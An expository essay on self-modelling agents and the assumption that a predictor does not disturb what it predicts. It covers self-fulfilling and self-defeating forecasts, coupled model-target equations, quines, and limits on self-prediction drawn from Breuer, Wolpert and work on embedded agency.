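# Self-modelling agents and the non-interference assumption in prediction

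## What does the non-interference assumption say?

A self-modelling agent is a system that contains a model of itself, or of a group to which it belongs, and uses that model to predict what will happen. Examples include a person estimating how long a job will take her and a robot working out whether its next step will put it in the path of a moving object. Such systems raise a problem that most theories of prediction leave out by assuming that a predictor does not disturb what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes.

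An astronomer can forecast an eclipse without considering whether her forecast will affect it. She calculates the time by applying the laws of motion to the positions and velocities of the sun, moon and earth. Publishing that time doesn't change how the moon moves, so the eclipse would happen at the same time and place even if she got the calculation wrong or never did it.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael describes a related case in *The Open Universe*. Engineers build a computer that holds a vast store of facts about the physical world and displays the answer to any factual question on its screen. Someone types, "Is the answer about to appear on this screen 'no'?" If the screen shows "no", the true answer was "yes", and if it shows "yes", the true answer was "no". Yet the question is about an ordinary physical event, the appearance of a word on a screen at a certain moment.

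### The assumption and its terms

The target process is the process whose behaviour someone wants to predict, such as the motion of the moon or the changing display. The model process is the physical computation that produces and updates the prediction, whether in a head, on paper or in a chip. The prediction is a value, or a set of probabilities, for some quantity in the target process. The two processes can overlap, as in the computer, where the circuits that compute the prediction also light the screen.

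The non-interference assumption is that the predicted quantity would be the same whatever the model process did. Let Y(m) be the value the quantity would take if the model process behaved in way m. The assumption holds when Y(m) = Y(m′) for all possible behaviours m and m′. Behaviour here includes the content of the prediction, the running of the computation, which takes time, energy and memory, and the learning that improves the model. Interference is any effect of the model process on the quantity it predicts.

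The assumption concerns one quantity at a time. An eclipse forecast changes the price of hotel rooms along the path of the shadow, so the assumption can hold for the eclipse but fail for hotel prices. The assumption is also a claim about what would have happened without the forecast. A run of correct forecasts cannot establish it, because the forecasts may have caused the outcomes they predicted.

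A predictor is embedded if it is part of the world it predicts, and external otherwise. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) illustrates the external kind with an idealised observer outside the universe. This observer's prediction is not a physical event, so it has no effects and the assumption holds automatically. An embedded predictor's forecast is physical, such as ink on paper or a pattern of activity in a brain, so it does have effects. Strictly speaking, the astronomer is also an embedded predictor.

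(Computer security has an older and separate use of the word. There, according to *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011), one user of a system interferes with another if the first user's actions can affect what the second can observe or do.)

### Where ordinary theory relies on it

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as loan applications marked with whether the borrower later defaulted. The standard theory treats the examples as draws from a fixed probability distribution. It scores a model by its risk, the average error on new draws, and can justify training on old examples because the new ones come from the same distribution. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) makes explicit that attempts to predict the label must not affect this distribution. This condition can fail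 if a lender charges higher rates to applicants whom its model marks as risky. The higher rates make default more likely, so the model helps produce the data that later confirm its predictions.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat interference as a matter of degree. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A change of size d in the parameters moves this distribution by at most ε times d, where ε is the sensitivity. When ε = 0, the distribution is the same whichever model is deployed, and the classical theory applies. This case is a narrower, statistical version of the non-interference assumption, because D(θ) includes only the effect of deploying a model, not any effect of training or running it.

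The classical picture is still the default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a fixed distribution among the assumptions of widely used supervised methods. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) say they aim to start the study of what a model can learn when people react to it. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the model's predictions while the wider population negates them, so the model looks good on the only data its makers can check.

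Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, needs more care because the agent is meant to change its world. The usual set-up treats the agent and the environment as separate. The agent sends an action to the environment, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents "dualistic". Their imaginary example is Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Their mathematical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal learning agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

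In this set-up the agent affects the environment only through its actions. Given the same action, the environment would respond the same way whatever the agent had predicted and however long it had computed. So the assumption still holds, but only for the environment's response to each possible action.

### Negative and positive interference

Ismael calls interference negative when a prediction tends to make itself false, as on the screen. In a second example, you bet one dollar to win 10,000 by predicting whether a simple deterministic switch will go up or down, but you must reveal your prediction to the switch, which is programmed to do the opposite. The switch is a counterpredictive device, meaning one built to do the opposite of any prediction of its behaviour that it receives. Such a device need not be exotic. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean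 Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a version with two lamps that flashes red when it receives the prediction "green" and green when it receives "red".

Positive interference occurs when a prediction helps make itself true, as in a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a man who fears that his commitment-shy lover will leave is so insecure that he drives her away. Or an influential analyst predicts that a stock will rise, and investors who trust the analyst buy it. Similarly, if the computer is asked whether the word about to appear is "yes", it will be right whether it answers "yes" or "no".

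The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, points out that programming a computer to answer the question in the screen example amounts to telling it to print "no" if it prints "yes" and "yes" if it prints "no". He thinks one can dismiss such instructions as plainly self-contradictory. That seems right about the instructions, but the objection does not apply to the switch, whose program is consistent and which any hobbyist could build. Rovelli still thinks interference matters, whether or not a paradox results, because he sees knowledge as a physical thing connected to action.

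The computer cannot avoid the problem by refusing to answer questions about its own screen either. A camera may record the screen, a person in the room may report the word to others, and current flows differently through the circuits depending on which word appears. Ismael argues that a computer that withheld judgement about its own screen would have to withhold it about all of these, and there is no general point at which it could stop.

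### Why more information does not remove it

Ismael holds that the failures occur because the predictor must give its answer in the one place where giving it changes the fact, not because it lacks information. A second computer with the same facts could answer the screen question correctly, and so could the first computer at any other time.

In the switch example, an onlooker who sees the bettor's prediction "up" go into the device can correctly predict that the switch will go down. The bettor may know the wiring just as well and still lose. Suppose she also learns that her own prediction will be "up". She can infer that the switch will go down, but if she then changes her prediction to "down", the switch goes up, and it is no longer true that she will predict "up". Ismael's 2019 paper explains that this happens because every route from the data to the switch's position passes through the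 prediction. Chance plays no part, since the switch is deterministic. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Ismael describes a source of unpredictability "independent of ignorance or indeterminism".

Information can still be useful under interference, even if the argument is right. If some prediction would still be correct after the target reacts to it, someone who knows how the target reacts may be able to find it, though no such prediction exists for the switch.

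Ismael also distinguishes interference from the disturbance that a measurement can cause, as when a parent turns on the light to see whether the children are asleep. She holds that in this case a fact existed independently of the attempt to find it out, and the attempt failed. Whether the example counts as disturbance rather than interference depends on what the parent is trying to find out. Turning on the light cannot change whether the children were asleep a moment ago, but it may well change whether they will be asleep in a minute, so a parent predicting the latter has to account for the light's effect.

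### Priors, updating and fixed points

Many theories of prediction start from a prior, which is a list of hypotheses with a probability for each before any evidence comes in. Bayesian updating then revises the probabilities by Bayes' law:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The new probability of hypothesis h, given evidence e, is its old probability multiplied by the probability of e if h is true, divided by the overall probability of e. Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses about a switch, that it always goes up and that it goes up at random half the time, and gives each a prior of 1/2. The probability of "always up" rises to 2/3 after one "up" and to 4/5 after two, but a single "down" would reduce it to zero.

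Now suppose the switch is the counterpredictive one and receives her forecasts. She forecasts "up" and the switch goes down, which rules out "always up". She becomes certain that the switch is random, although it is deterministic. No later evidence can correct her, because updating only moves probability among hypotheses already in the prior, and neither of hers involves forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant use "realizability" for the condition that the prior gives the true environment positive probability. Game theorists call the same condition a grain of truth.

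Mathematically, updating changes beliefs but not the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes a design for an AI system that makes predictions, relies on this distinction. It treats learning from data as a change of belief and the deployed output as an intervention, an act that sets a variable in the world. The distinction is an idealisation for an embedded predictor, because a physical machine has to do the updating.

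Let f(p) be the outcome that follows when the prediction is p. A prediction is self-consistent if it is true even after it has had its effects, which means that f(p) = p. Such a prediction is called a fixed point of f, because f returns it unchanged.

| Case | Outcome after each possible prediction | Self-consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse due in the morning | "morning" → morning; "afternoon" → morning | "morning" |
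| Counterpredictive switch | "up" → down; "down" → up | none |
| Is the next word on the screen "yes"? | "yes" → yes; "no" → no | both |

Numerical forecasts can fall between these extremes. Suppose 1,200 cars would use a road if nobody published a forecast, and one driver stays away for every two cars in a published forecast. Publishing a forecast of p cars then results in 1,200 − p/2 cars. A forecast of 1,200 would be correct if kept secret, but publishing it results in only 600 cars. A published forecast of 800 is correct because 800 cars then use the road.

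### Embedded agents

Predictors that also act face the same difficulty with more at stake. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. An embedded agent, in their sense, has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. They warn that these traits are entangled.

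The lack of clean channels and the shared material matter most for prediction, because they let the model process affect its target. Small size also limits how much detail a model can hold, even if the model affects nothing. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the model's effect on its target with a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. An accurate map is possible if the territory stays fixed, but "because the map is in the world, different maps create different worlds".

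Embedded predictors can still predict a great deal. Rummens and Cuypers deny only that any part of a universe could predict all of that universe's future events, and one counterpredictive device is enough to refute that claim. Their example of a prediction that still works is the orbit of Jupiter. Gravity has unlimited range, so the matter moving in an astronomer's computer does pull on the planet, but far too weakly to matter for any forecast of its position. Ismael likewise treats interference as negligible for cosmology or for the tides in New Zealand, and as highly disruptive in social life, where people act on what they think others expect of them. Rummens and Cuypers add that a forecast is never completely separate from its target, and is separate enough only for some problems and purposes. A forecaster therefore has to ask, for each quantity, how strongly it depends on the forecast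 and whether any forecast can be correct despite that dependence.

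## How can self-modelling be described as two parallel processes?

A prediction comes from a physical process, so a full description needs two rules, one for how the target process changes and one for how the model process changes. Let x be the state of the target at some moment, meaning everything about it that bears on what it does next, and let m be the state of the model process. From here on a prime marks the state one step later, so x' is the state that follows x. Without interference the two processes follow

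x' = f(x)

m' = g(m, x)

The target's next state depends only on its present state. The model's next state depends on its own present state and on whatever reaches it from the target. In the eclipse case, x describes the sun, moon and earth, and m holds the astronomer's figures, which she revises after each observation. Ismael observes that most day-to-day physics provisionally separates the investigator from the system under investigation. In these equations, the separation means that f does not depend on m.

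The idea of a model as a second physical process running beside the first is old. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates, meaning that it "works in the same way as the process it parallels", at least in the respects that matter at the time. His example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations of different frequencies to closely follow the height of the tide at a given place. To make a prediction, someone translates the outside process into positions of the gears, runs the machine, and translates the final positions back into a statement about the tide. Craik suggested that brains work in the same way, with patterns of nerve activity in place of gears.

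### Adding interference

If the model process affects the target, m has to appear in the target's rule as well:

x' = f(x, m)

m' = g(m, x)

Craik gives a simple case, though for another purpose. He looked for models in inorganic nature and found hardly any. The closest was the thin trickle of water that runs from a mountain spring to the sea ahead of the larger flow. The trickle indicates where the later water will go, but it also smooths the channel that water follows.

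The investor George Soros (2014) describes the same loop in words in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*. He says people's thinking has a "cognitive function", in which the world shapes their beliefs, and a "manipulative function", in which their beliefs shape the world. When both operate at once, he argues, neither has a truly independent variable. In the pair of equations, this means that one cannot work out the future of x without also working out the future of m. Soros also claims that the loop creates indeterminacy and arises only where there are thinking participants, but the equations support neither claim. If f and g are deterministic, the starting states of x and m determine all their later states, and neither rule requires a mind.

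Vural (2011), in *When Models Interact with their Subjects*, simulated such a loop with 10,000 people, each in state A or state B. A scientist samples 500 of them and publishes which state is more common, and each person has a 5% chance of hearing the result. Suppose 60% are in state A, so the scientist almost certainly reports a majority for A. In a "prediction seeking" population, people in B who hear the report switch to A, which on average raises A's share to 62%. In a "prediction avoiding" population, people in A who hear it switch to B, which on average lowers A's share to 57%. The next scientist samples the changed population, and the cycle repeats. Seekers drift towards unanimity, while avoiders hover around an even split, where each report tends to make itself false.

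### When the model is part of the target

Vural's scientist stands outside the population. In self-modelling the model process is part of the target, so the state x has two parts, x = (m, r), where r is the rest of the system. Each part has its own rule:

m' = g(m, r)

r' = h(m, r)

Together, these two rules give the whole next state from the whole present state. The system therefore obeys a rule of the form x' = F(x), as the moon does, and one cannot tell from that form whether there is any interference. To find out, one has to check whether h depends on m. The "dualistic" agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe act only through set channels, but here m can affect r by any physical route, including heat and shared memory.

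For a group, x = (m1, ..., mn, r), where m1 to mn are the model processes of the n members. When one member tries to predict the group, the other members' models are part of the target. Varying a single model can have a much smaller effect than varying all of them together. If one driver out of a thousand receives a different traffic forecast, at most one car changes its route directly, but a different forecast for everyone could empty the road.

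The non-interference assumption has to be about a chosen quantity, q(x), which one can read off the state at the time in question, as with the eclipse and the hotel prices. If it were about x as a whole, it would fail for every self-modelling system, because any change in m is a change in x. One can test the assumption by starting the system twice with the same r but a different m, letting both copies run, and comparing q at the end. The assumption holds for q if every possible m leads to the same value. The test fixes r only at the start, because holding it fixed throughout would hide every effect that passes from the model through the rest of the system. A quantity can also depend on m directly, as when a program forecasts its own next forecast.

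Vural also simulated experimenters who measure a fixed quantity and compare each result with the average of recent publications. If the two disagree by more than their margins of error, the experimenters suspect a fault and repeat the measurement. The non-interference assumption holds for the lifetime of the neutron, which does not depend on what physicists believe about it, but fails for the next published value. In the simulation, the published values still approach the true one, but more slowly when experimenters take more past papers into account. Vural reports good agreement with the historical record for the neutron and for another particle, the Lambda. This is weak evidence that this bias toward earlier results shaped the record, because he started each simulation from real data and chose a different number of past papers for each particle.

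### A server that forecasts its own load

A worked example can separate the three kinds of interference. A server, a computer that handles requests from other computers, runs a program that forecasts the server's own load. Requests from users produce a background load of 60 units, and the forecasting program adds 10. To protect itself from overload, the server sheds half of any forecast load above 50 by turning requests away. For a forecast p of 50 or more, the actual load is therefore

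load = 60 + 10 − (p − 50)/2

A forecast of 60 makes the server shed 5 units, which leaves a load of 65. A forecast of 70 makes it shed 10, which leaves a load of 60. A forecast of p produces a load of 95 − p/2, so the forecast is correct when p = 95 − p/2, which gives p ≈ 63.3.

The content effect is the change in load that comes from acting on the forecast. Raising the forecast from 60 to 70 lowers the load by 5, even though the program does the same amount of work. The running effect is the 10 units that the program uses regardless of the number it produces. Moving the program to a separate machine removes only the running effect from the server, while having the server ignore the forecast removes only the content effect.

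| Where the program runs | Server acts on the forecast? | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | No | 60 |
| On the server | No | 70 |
| Separate machine | Yes | 56.7 |
| On the server | Yes | 63.3 |
| On the server, refined version | Yes | 66 |

The last row shows the learning effect. Suppose the program refines its model, and the new version uses 14 units instead of 10. The old forecast of 63.3 was correct before the change, but it would now produce a load of 67.3. The correct forecast rises to 66, less than 4 units higher, because a higher forecast also makes the server shed more load.

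In this example, learning has an effect only by increasing the energy needed to run the model. Learning has an effect separate from that of running the model when it changes the parts that produce the behaviour. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes an argument by Watson and colleagues about collections of self-interested units, such as cells that come to form a larger organism. Selection or reinforcement changes the strength of the relationships between the units, much as training changes the connections in a neural network. The collection thereby builds a model of its own structure, becoming what Watson and colleagues call a "self-modelling dynamical system". Those same relationships govern how the collection behaves, so every improvement in the model also changes its target, even if the new version uses no more energy than the old.

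The program could also find the correct forecast without being given any of these formulas. Suppose it uses 10 units and always forecasts the last load it observed. If the first forecast is 60, the loads are 65, 62.5, 63.75 and so on, and each error is half the size of the one before. This works because g copies the load into the model, while the shedding rule halves and reverses any deviation. The forecasts would not settle this way if the server overreacted.

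All of this concerns the total load. The non-interference assumption may still hold for the number of requests users send, as long as users don't respond to being turned away.

### The deletion test in computer security

Computer security has a formal version of this kind of test. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted to define exactly when secret activity on a shared computer has no visible effect on other users. They describe the computer as a machine with a set of states, a set of users, and commands that change the state. A separate output function specifies what each user sees in each state.

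Let w be any history of commands, and let w − G be the same history after deleting every command that came from a group of users G. Let see(w, u) be what user u sees after w. Group G does not interfere with a second group if

see(w, u) = see(w − G, u)

for every history w and every user u in the second group. In one of their examples, a set of commands can create, change and delete a file, but those commands do not interfere with u. If the file did not exist at the start, u will always find that there is no such file, whatever anyone has done with those commands.

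Because the deletion condition applies to every history, it covers differences between any two behaviours of the model process, as the non-interference assumption does, and not just the difference between activity and inactivity. Two histories that differ only in what G did become identical once G's commands are deleted. If deleting those commands never changes what u sees, u must see the same thing in both histories.

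In applying the test to prediction, the model process replaces G and the chosen quantity q replaces what u sees. Goguen and Meseguer also define a finer version that deletes only certain commands by certain users, which can isolate a single kind of interference. For example, the server's load is 65 when the forecast is 60. Deleting only the step that passes the forecast to the shedding rule gives a load of 70, so the content effect is −5. Deleting the whole program gives a load of 60, so the running effect is the difference between 70 and 60, or +10.

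The match is not perfect, however. The state of their machine changes only when someone issues a command, so it doesn't reflect the time and electricity a command uses unless the designer includes them. They also leave out information that users obtain outside the system. If a security engineer or forecaster overlooks one of these routes for information, the system leaks or the forecast is wrong.

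The test for q must also specify which values of m count as possible for a given r. A model's contents usually depend on what has happened in the rest of the system, so some combinations of m and r could never occur. Goguen and Meseguer address a similar problem in machines where users' permissions can change, since such a machine cannot in general reach every combination of an ordinary state and a table of permissions. Allowing more values of m for each r makes the assumption harder to satisfy.

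### Where the formulation comes from

The coupled equations do not appear to have an established name as a theory of parallel processes. They are a reconstruction that joins Craik's physical models to Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test and draws on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In *Anticipatory Systems*, written in 1979, Rosen (2012) studies systems that contain predictive models of themselves or their environment and use the predictions to control their present behaviour. In the equations, this behaviour depends on m, which holds a prediction but exists in the present, although such a system can seem to violate causality by depending on the future. Rosen asked how merely containing a model, good or bad, affects the behaviour of the whole system.

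The closest match is Poli's (2014) summary of Rosen's scheme in *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*. Poli pairs an ordinary system S with a second system M, which models S and must run faster than it, so an observer can look at M to learn about a later state of S. For Poli, the novelty comes in the next step, where M and S can interact. The equations above omit the speed requirement, since both processes advance one step at a time. To forecast an event before it happens, g must complete several steps of inference in the time the target takes for one.

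Craik had also suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives. He presented this as an advantage because the organism could react to dangers before they arose, but he did not ask whether running the model would alter the outcome.

### What makes m a model?

The equations do not require m to represent x. A stone that warms in the sun and shades the ground beneath it also has a state that depends on its surroundings and affects them. The server example avoids this difficulty by stipulating that a particular number represents the load.

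One way to fill the gap is to make Craik's similarity of structure exact. Let T be a translation that assigns a state of the model to each state of the target. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*, a commentary on a result in control theory, counts one system as a model of another if

g(T(x)) = T(f(x))

where g is here the model's rule when it runs by itself. Translating the present state and then running the model gives the same result as letting the target change and then translating. The definition also requires T to give different target states different translations, so the model needs at least as many possible states as its target.

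*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), by Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, uses a definition that allows a smaller model, because the translation can discard some of the target's complexity. This is more realistic, but it also allows what they call trivial models. Suppose x = (m, r), where m is a sealed clock inside a computer, r is the rest of the computer, and neither affects the other. The translation that discards r and keeps m satisfies the definition, so the clock counts as a model of the whole computer, even though reading it would reveal nothing about the rest.

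Similarity of structure also does not guarantee a correct forecast under interference. A program could simulate the server perfectly except for the shedding rule, add 60 and 10, and forecast 70, but the load would then be 60. To forecast correctly, the program has to model how the server responds to its forecast.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach and treats a model as partly a matter of interpretation. It describes an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. An observer assigns to each state of the agent a set of environment states that the agent supposedly believes possible. The assignment is consistent if these sets change as a reasoner's beliefs would. After each action and sensor reading, the new set must include every environment state that could have followed from the old set, given that action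 and reading.

Virgo and colleagues then prove that one can interpret any good regulator in this way. A good regulator is an agent that, from some starting point, keeps the combined system within a range of states the observer has labelled good. The result revises Conant and Ashby's (1970) well-known claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Virgo and colleagues point out that the older theorem covers only some good regulators.

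Their own theorem is easy to satisfy. A doorstop has only one state, yet it keeps the door open, so an observer may interpret it as always believing that the door is in one of the good positions. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose state changes in complicated ways as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The theorem is also of limited use for self-modelling. It covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, but the model that an observer may attribute to the organism is a model of its environment.

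Even if the observer has to choose what m stands for, the distinction between content and running effects in the server mostly does not depend on that choice. The shedding rule responds to one particular number and treats it as a load, so part of the system determines which feature of m acts as the forecast. The heat from the processor affects the machine however anyone interprets the number. The distinction is less clear when a forecast of heavy load takes longer to compute than a forecast of light load, since the computing time then varies with the answer. By the definitions used here, the extra computing time is still a running effect, because it arises without anything acting on the forecast's content.

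Requiring a history of interaction may narrow the choice further. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that an organism becomes anticipatory in Rosen's sense as its regulatory network and its environment affect each other over time, until the network's dynamics match the relevant dynamics of the environment. On this view, m is a model because of how it came to track its target. That would exclude the doorstop, but it would also seem to exclude a model that an engineer installs ready-made, such as Kelvin's pulleys.

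A last difficulty concerns the division of x into m and r. The software researcher Landauer distinguishes systems that keep code and models side by side from his own self-modelling systems, in which the models are the code and the system's behaviour comes from interpreting them. One can still write x = (m, r) for such a system, with the interpreter and the hardware in r. But changing m changes the program the system runs, so the non-interference assumption fails for almost any quantity that depends on the system's behaviour.

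## Can a system contain a complete model of itself?

Whether a system can contain a complete model of itself depends on what "complete" means. A system can hold a description of itself, such as its source code. Only in special cases can it hold a record of its whole current state, down to the last bit of memory. It cannot work out everything it will do, step by step, before it does it.

### Holding a description of oneself

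Even self-description can look paradoxical. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within*, a paper on the foundations of quantum theory, notes that a machine that reproduces would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, that copy would need another, and so on for ever. A program that tries to print itself has the same problem. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) gives a Python example in which a print instruction reproduces the text it applies to but not the instruction itself. Adding another instruction to print the first leaves the new one unprinted.

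Programs that print their own source code exist all the same. Programmers call them quines, and the trick also works in English:

Write the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quotation. The instruction avoids a regress by using the same words once as a command and once as text to copy. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) calls the two parts of such a program Alice and Bob, neither of which contains the whole program. Alice prints a description of Bob, and Bob reconstructs Alice from that output. In the English version, Alice is the quotation and Bob is the command, which reconstructs the quotation by putting quotation marks around its contents.

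The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. Let T(p, x) be any computation that takes the source code p of a program and an ordinary input x. The theorem guarantees that there is a program r for which

r(x) = T(r, x)

for every input x. In other words, r behaves as if someone had handed it its own source code. If T simply returns p, then r is a quine. If T counts the characters in p, then r prints its own length. T could also search p for errors or start to simulate it. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses the theorem to show that a deterministic system able to run any program can hold a complete theory of itself, though the paper also warns against confusing determinism with predictability.

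The theorem does not show that a system could discover its own description. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* credits John von Neumann with a distinction between "passive" self-description, which an outside agent supplies, and "active" self-description, which the system obtains by inspecting itself. A finite system can hold a passive description and use it to simulate itself, but in general it cannot obtain one actively. One reason is that no general procedure can infer a machine's rule from its behaviour. Another is that a test that reveals one feature of a machine can change the machine and make another feature impossible to find.

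### Holding one's current state

Source code leaves out most of a running program's current state. For example, two servers can run the same code while holding different requests in memory. A complete model would need to include the current value of every bit.

Suppose the whole system has N bits of memory and the part that holds the model has n, where n is smaller than N. The whole has 2^N possible states and the part has 2^n. If N is 3 and n is 2, the whole has eight states and the part has four, so at least two states of the whole must correspond to the same state of the part. The part's state is then not enough to determine which of them the whole is in. On average, 2^(N − n) states of the whole correspond to each state of the part, and this number doubles with each additional bit the part lacks.

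Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that the observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if both leave the observer in the same state, and that at least one such pair always exists. For classical systems, the paper gives the same reason as the counting argument, that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

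Breuer's theorem concerns the ability to distinguish *all* of a system's states, but a system may never enter most of them. Consider an N-bit memory with two equal halves, in which the hardware instantly copies every change in one half to the other. Each half then determines the state of the whole exactly. This is consistent with the theorem because the copying confines the memory to 2^(N/2) of its 2^N states, which is as many as one half can distinguish. However, if the copying fails, the failure can't be detected from the left half alone, because its contents can be the same whether or not the right half matches. A system can therefore hold a complete model of its current state if it stays within few enough states, but the model alone is not enough to confirm that it has.

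*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* suggests that an observer could escape the regress as a quine does, with two halves of one individual observing each other. The halves can easily hold fixed descriptions of each other, but the restriction on the mirrored memory also applies to them if each must hold the other's changing state in full.

Counting also works only for finite systems, because part of an infinite set can have as many members as the whole. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) reaches a conclusion similar to Breuer's without comparing sizes. He calls an observation of a property perfect if the observer's setting gives the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. He then shows that observers have some properties that they cannot observe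 perfectly in themselves, using a diagonal argument, which constructs a case that rules out each candidate in turn.

Such an argument can start by calling a state s a no-state if an observer in s would answer "no" when it tested itself. Suppose that in some state m the observer could correctly test whether any given state is a no-state, and that it tests m itself. If it answers "yes", m is a no-state, so its answer must be "no". If it answers "no", m is not a no-state, so its answer must be "yes". Both cases are contradictory, so no such m can exist, however large the observer. Aerts identifies a state with all the properties the system has in it, so he concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. But one contrived property is enough for that conclusion, so we learn little from it about how much of itself an observer has to miss.

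### Computing every step in advance

A program with access to its own source code can start to simulate itself. Suppose it must simulate every step up to and including its next action before it acts. The simulated program has the same code, so it also begins by simulating itself, and that simulation begins another.

Let T be the number of steps the program takes before it acts. Simulating those steps one by one takes at least T steps, and using the result takes at least one more, so

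T ≥ T + 1

No finite number of steps satisfies this condition, so the program never acts. A faster processor would not help, because it would shorten each step without reducing the number of steps.

The program can still reconstruct its steps afterwards. With unlimited time and memory, a small program in a computable world could eventually write down everything that happens there, but it would write down many events too late to predict them.

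The regress also depends on the program being unable to skip steps. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "done" can predict that output from its code without first doing the count. Such shortcuts are not always available. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A particular program may still be able to establish some facts about itself quickly.

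A designer could stop the regress by having the program simulate a version of itself that lacks the self-simulation. That version does not start another simulation, so the calculation can finish. But the forecast is then about a different program, and it is correct only if the missing part does not affect the quantity being predicted. For example, the simplified version might act at noon, while the real program spends an hour running the simulation and acts at one o'clock. The forecast could then be right about the action but wrong about its time.

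### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers is subject to some limits, even if it does not use simulation. These limits do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of the device, and they would apply even to a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer.

His definition of an inference device starts from the set U of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on that set. In history u, X(u) is the device's setup, which includes its program and the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, "yes" or "no". Let Γ(u) be the quantity of interest, such as the colour of a traffic light at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

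Y(u) = "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ

For each of the questions "Is the traffic light red?", "Is it amber?" and "Is it green?", the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert calls this weak inference. It is a worst-case standard because a malicious demon may choose which question to ask.

He proves that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity it does not infer. In his example, a computer in a deterministic, classical universe gives its answer at time t. H is the set of states that the universe could be in at some later time if the computer's display shows "yes" at t. The computer has to answer whether the universe will be outside H at that later time. If it answers "yes", it is wrong, because the universe will be inside H. If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because the universe will be outside H, provided the laws of physics never turn two different states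 into the same one.

Giving the computer more time would not help, and neither would writing the correct answer into its program. The question resembles the one about the word on the screen, but it requires only the definition of H, not a device that reads the answer and does the opposite. Wolpert concludes that "in a limited sense" the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to claim that someone with sufficient knowledge of the present could predict the future without error.

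The limit is narrower than this may suggest. If the computer is asked instead whether the universe will be *inside* H, it will be right whatever it answers. An onlooker who knows how to construct H can also get the truth by reversing the computer's wrong answer. The display therefore contains the information, and the computer fails only because weak inference requires a correct answer to both versions of the question. Wolpert also shows that for any collection of quantities, each of which can take at least two values within some restricted set of histories, some device, in his abstract sense, infers them all. He notes that people usually want particular quantities, so the unavoidable limits are often irrelevant.

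Strong inference is a stricter relation, analogous to a universal computer's ability to imitate any other computer. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), no two devices can strongly infer each other. Alice and Bob can each hold a description of the other, but at most one of them can strongly infer the other.

### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

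Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy is too small to store an accurate, detailed model of her environment. A fully detailed model would have to include Emmy in full detail, which would make her self-model as big as she is. They conclude that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself. Quines show that an agent can contain its own source code, but the counting argument supports their claim if Emmy has to be able to represent every state she might be in.

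Some readers of the essay have looked for ways around this. One pointed out that many fractals, patterns that repeat at ever smaller scales, contain exact miniature copies of themselves. Similarly, a perfect map on the floor of the room it depicts would show the map, which would show a smaller map, and so on. If each map is a tenth as wide as what it depicts and the room is ten metres wide, the eleventh map is about as wide as an atom. Another reader replied that exact copies of this kind need infinite sets, whereas real computers have finite memory. That reply seems decisive for any agent someone could build.

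Compression is more promising, because a model does not have to list every fact about its target if it can work out each fact on request. A short program can represent a billion identical records. In the online discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, an instalment of the same essay, one reader points out that no method can losslessly compress every file, but zipping files works in everyday use because real data have structure. Still, n bits can label at most 2^n states under any code. Compression can therefore give an agent an exact record of its own state only if its possible states are regular enough, as they are in the mirrored memory.

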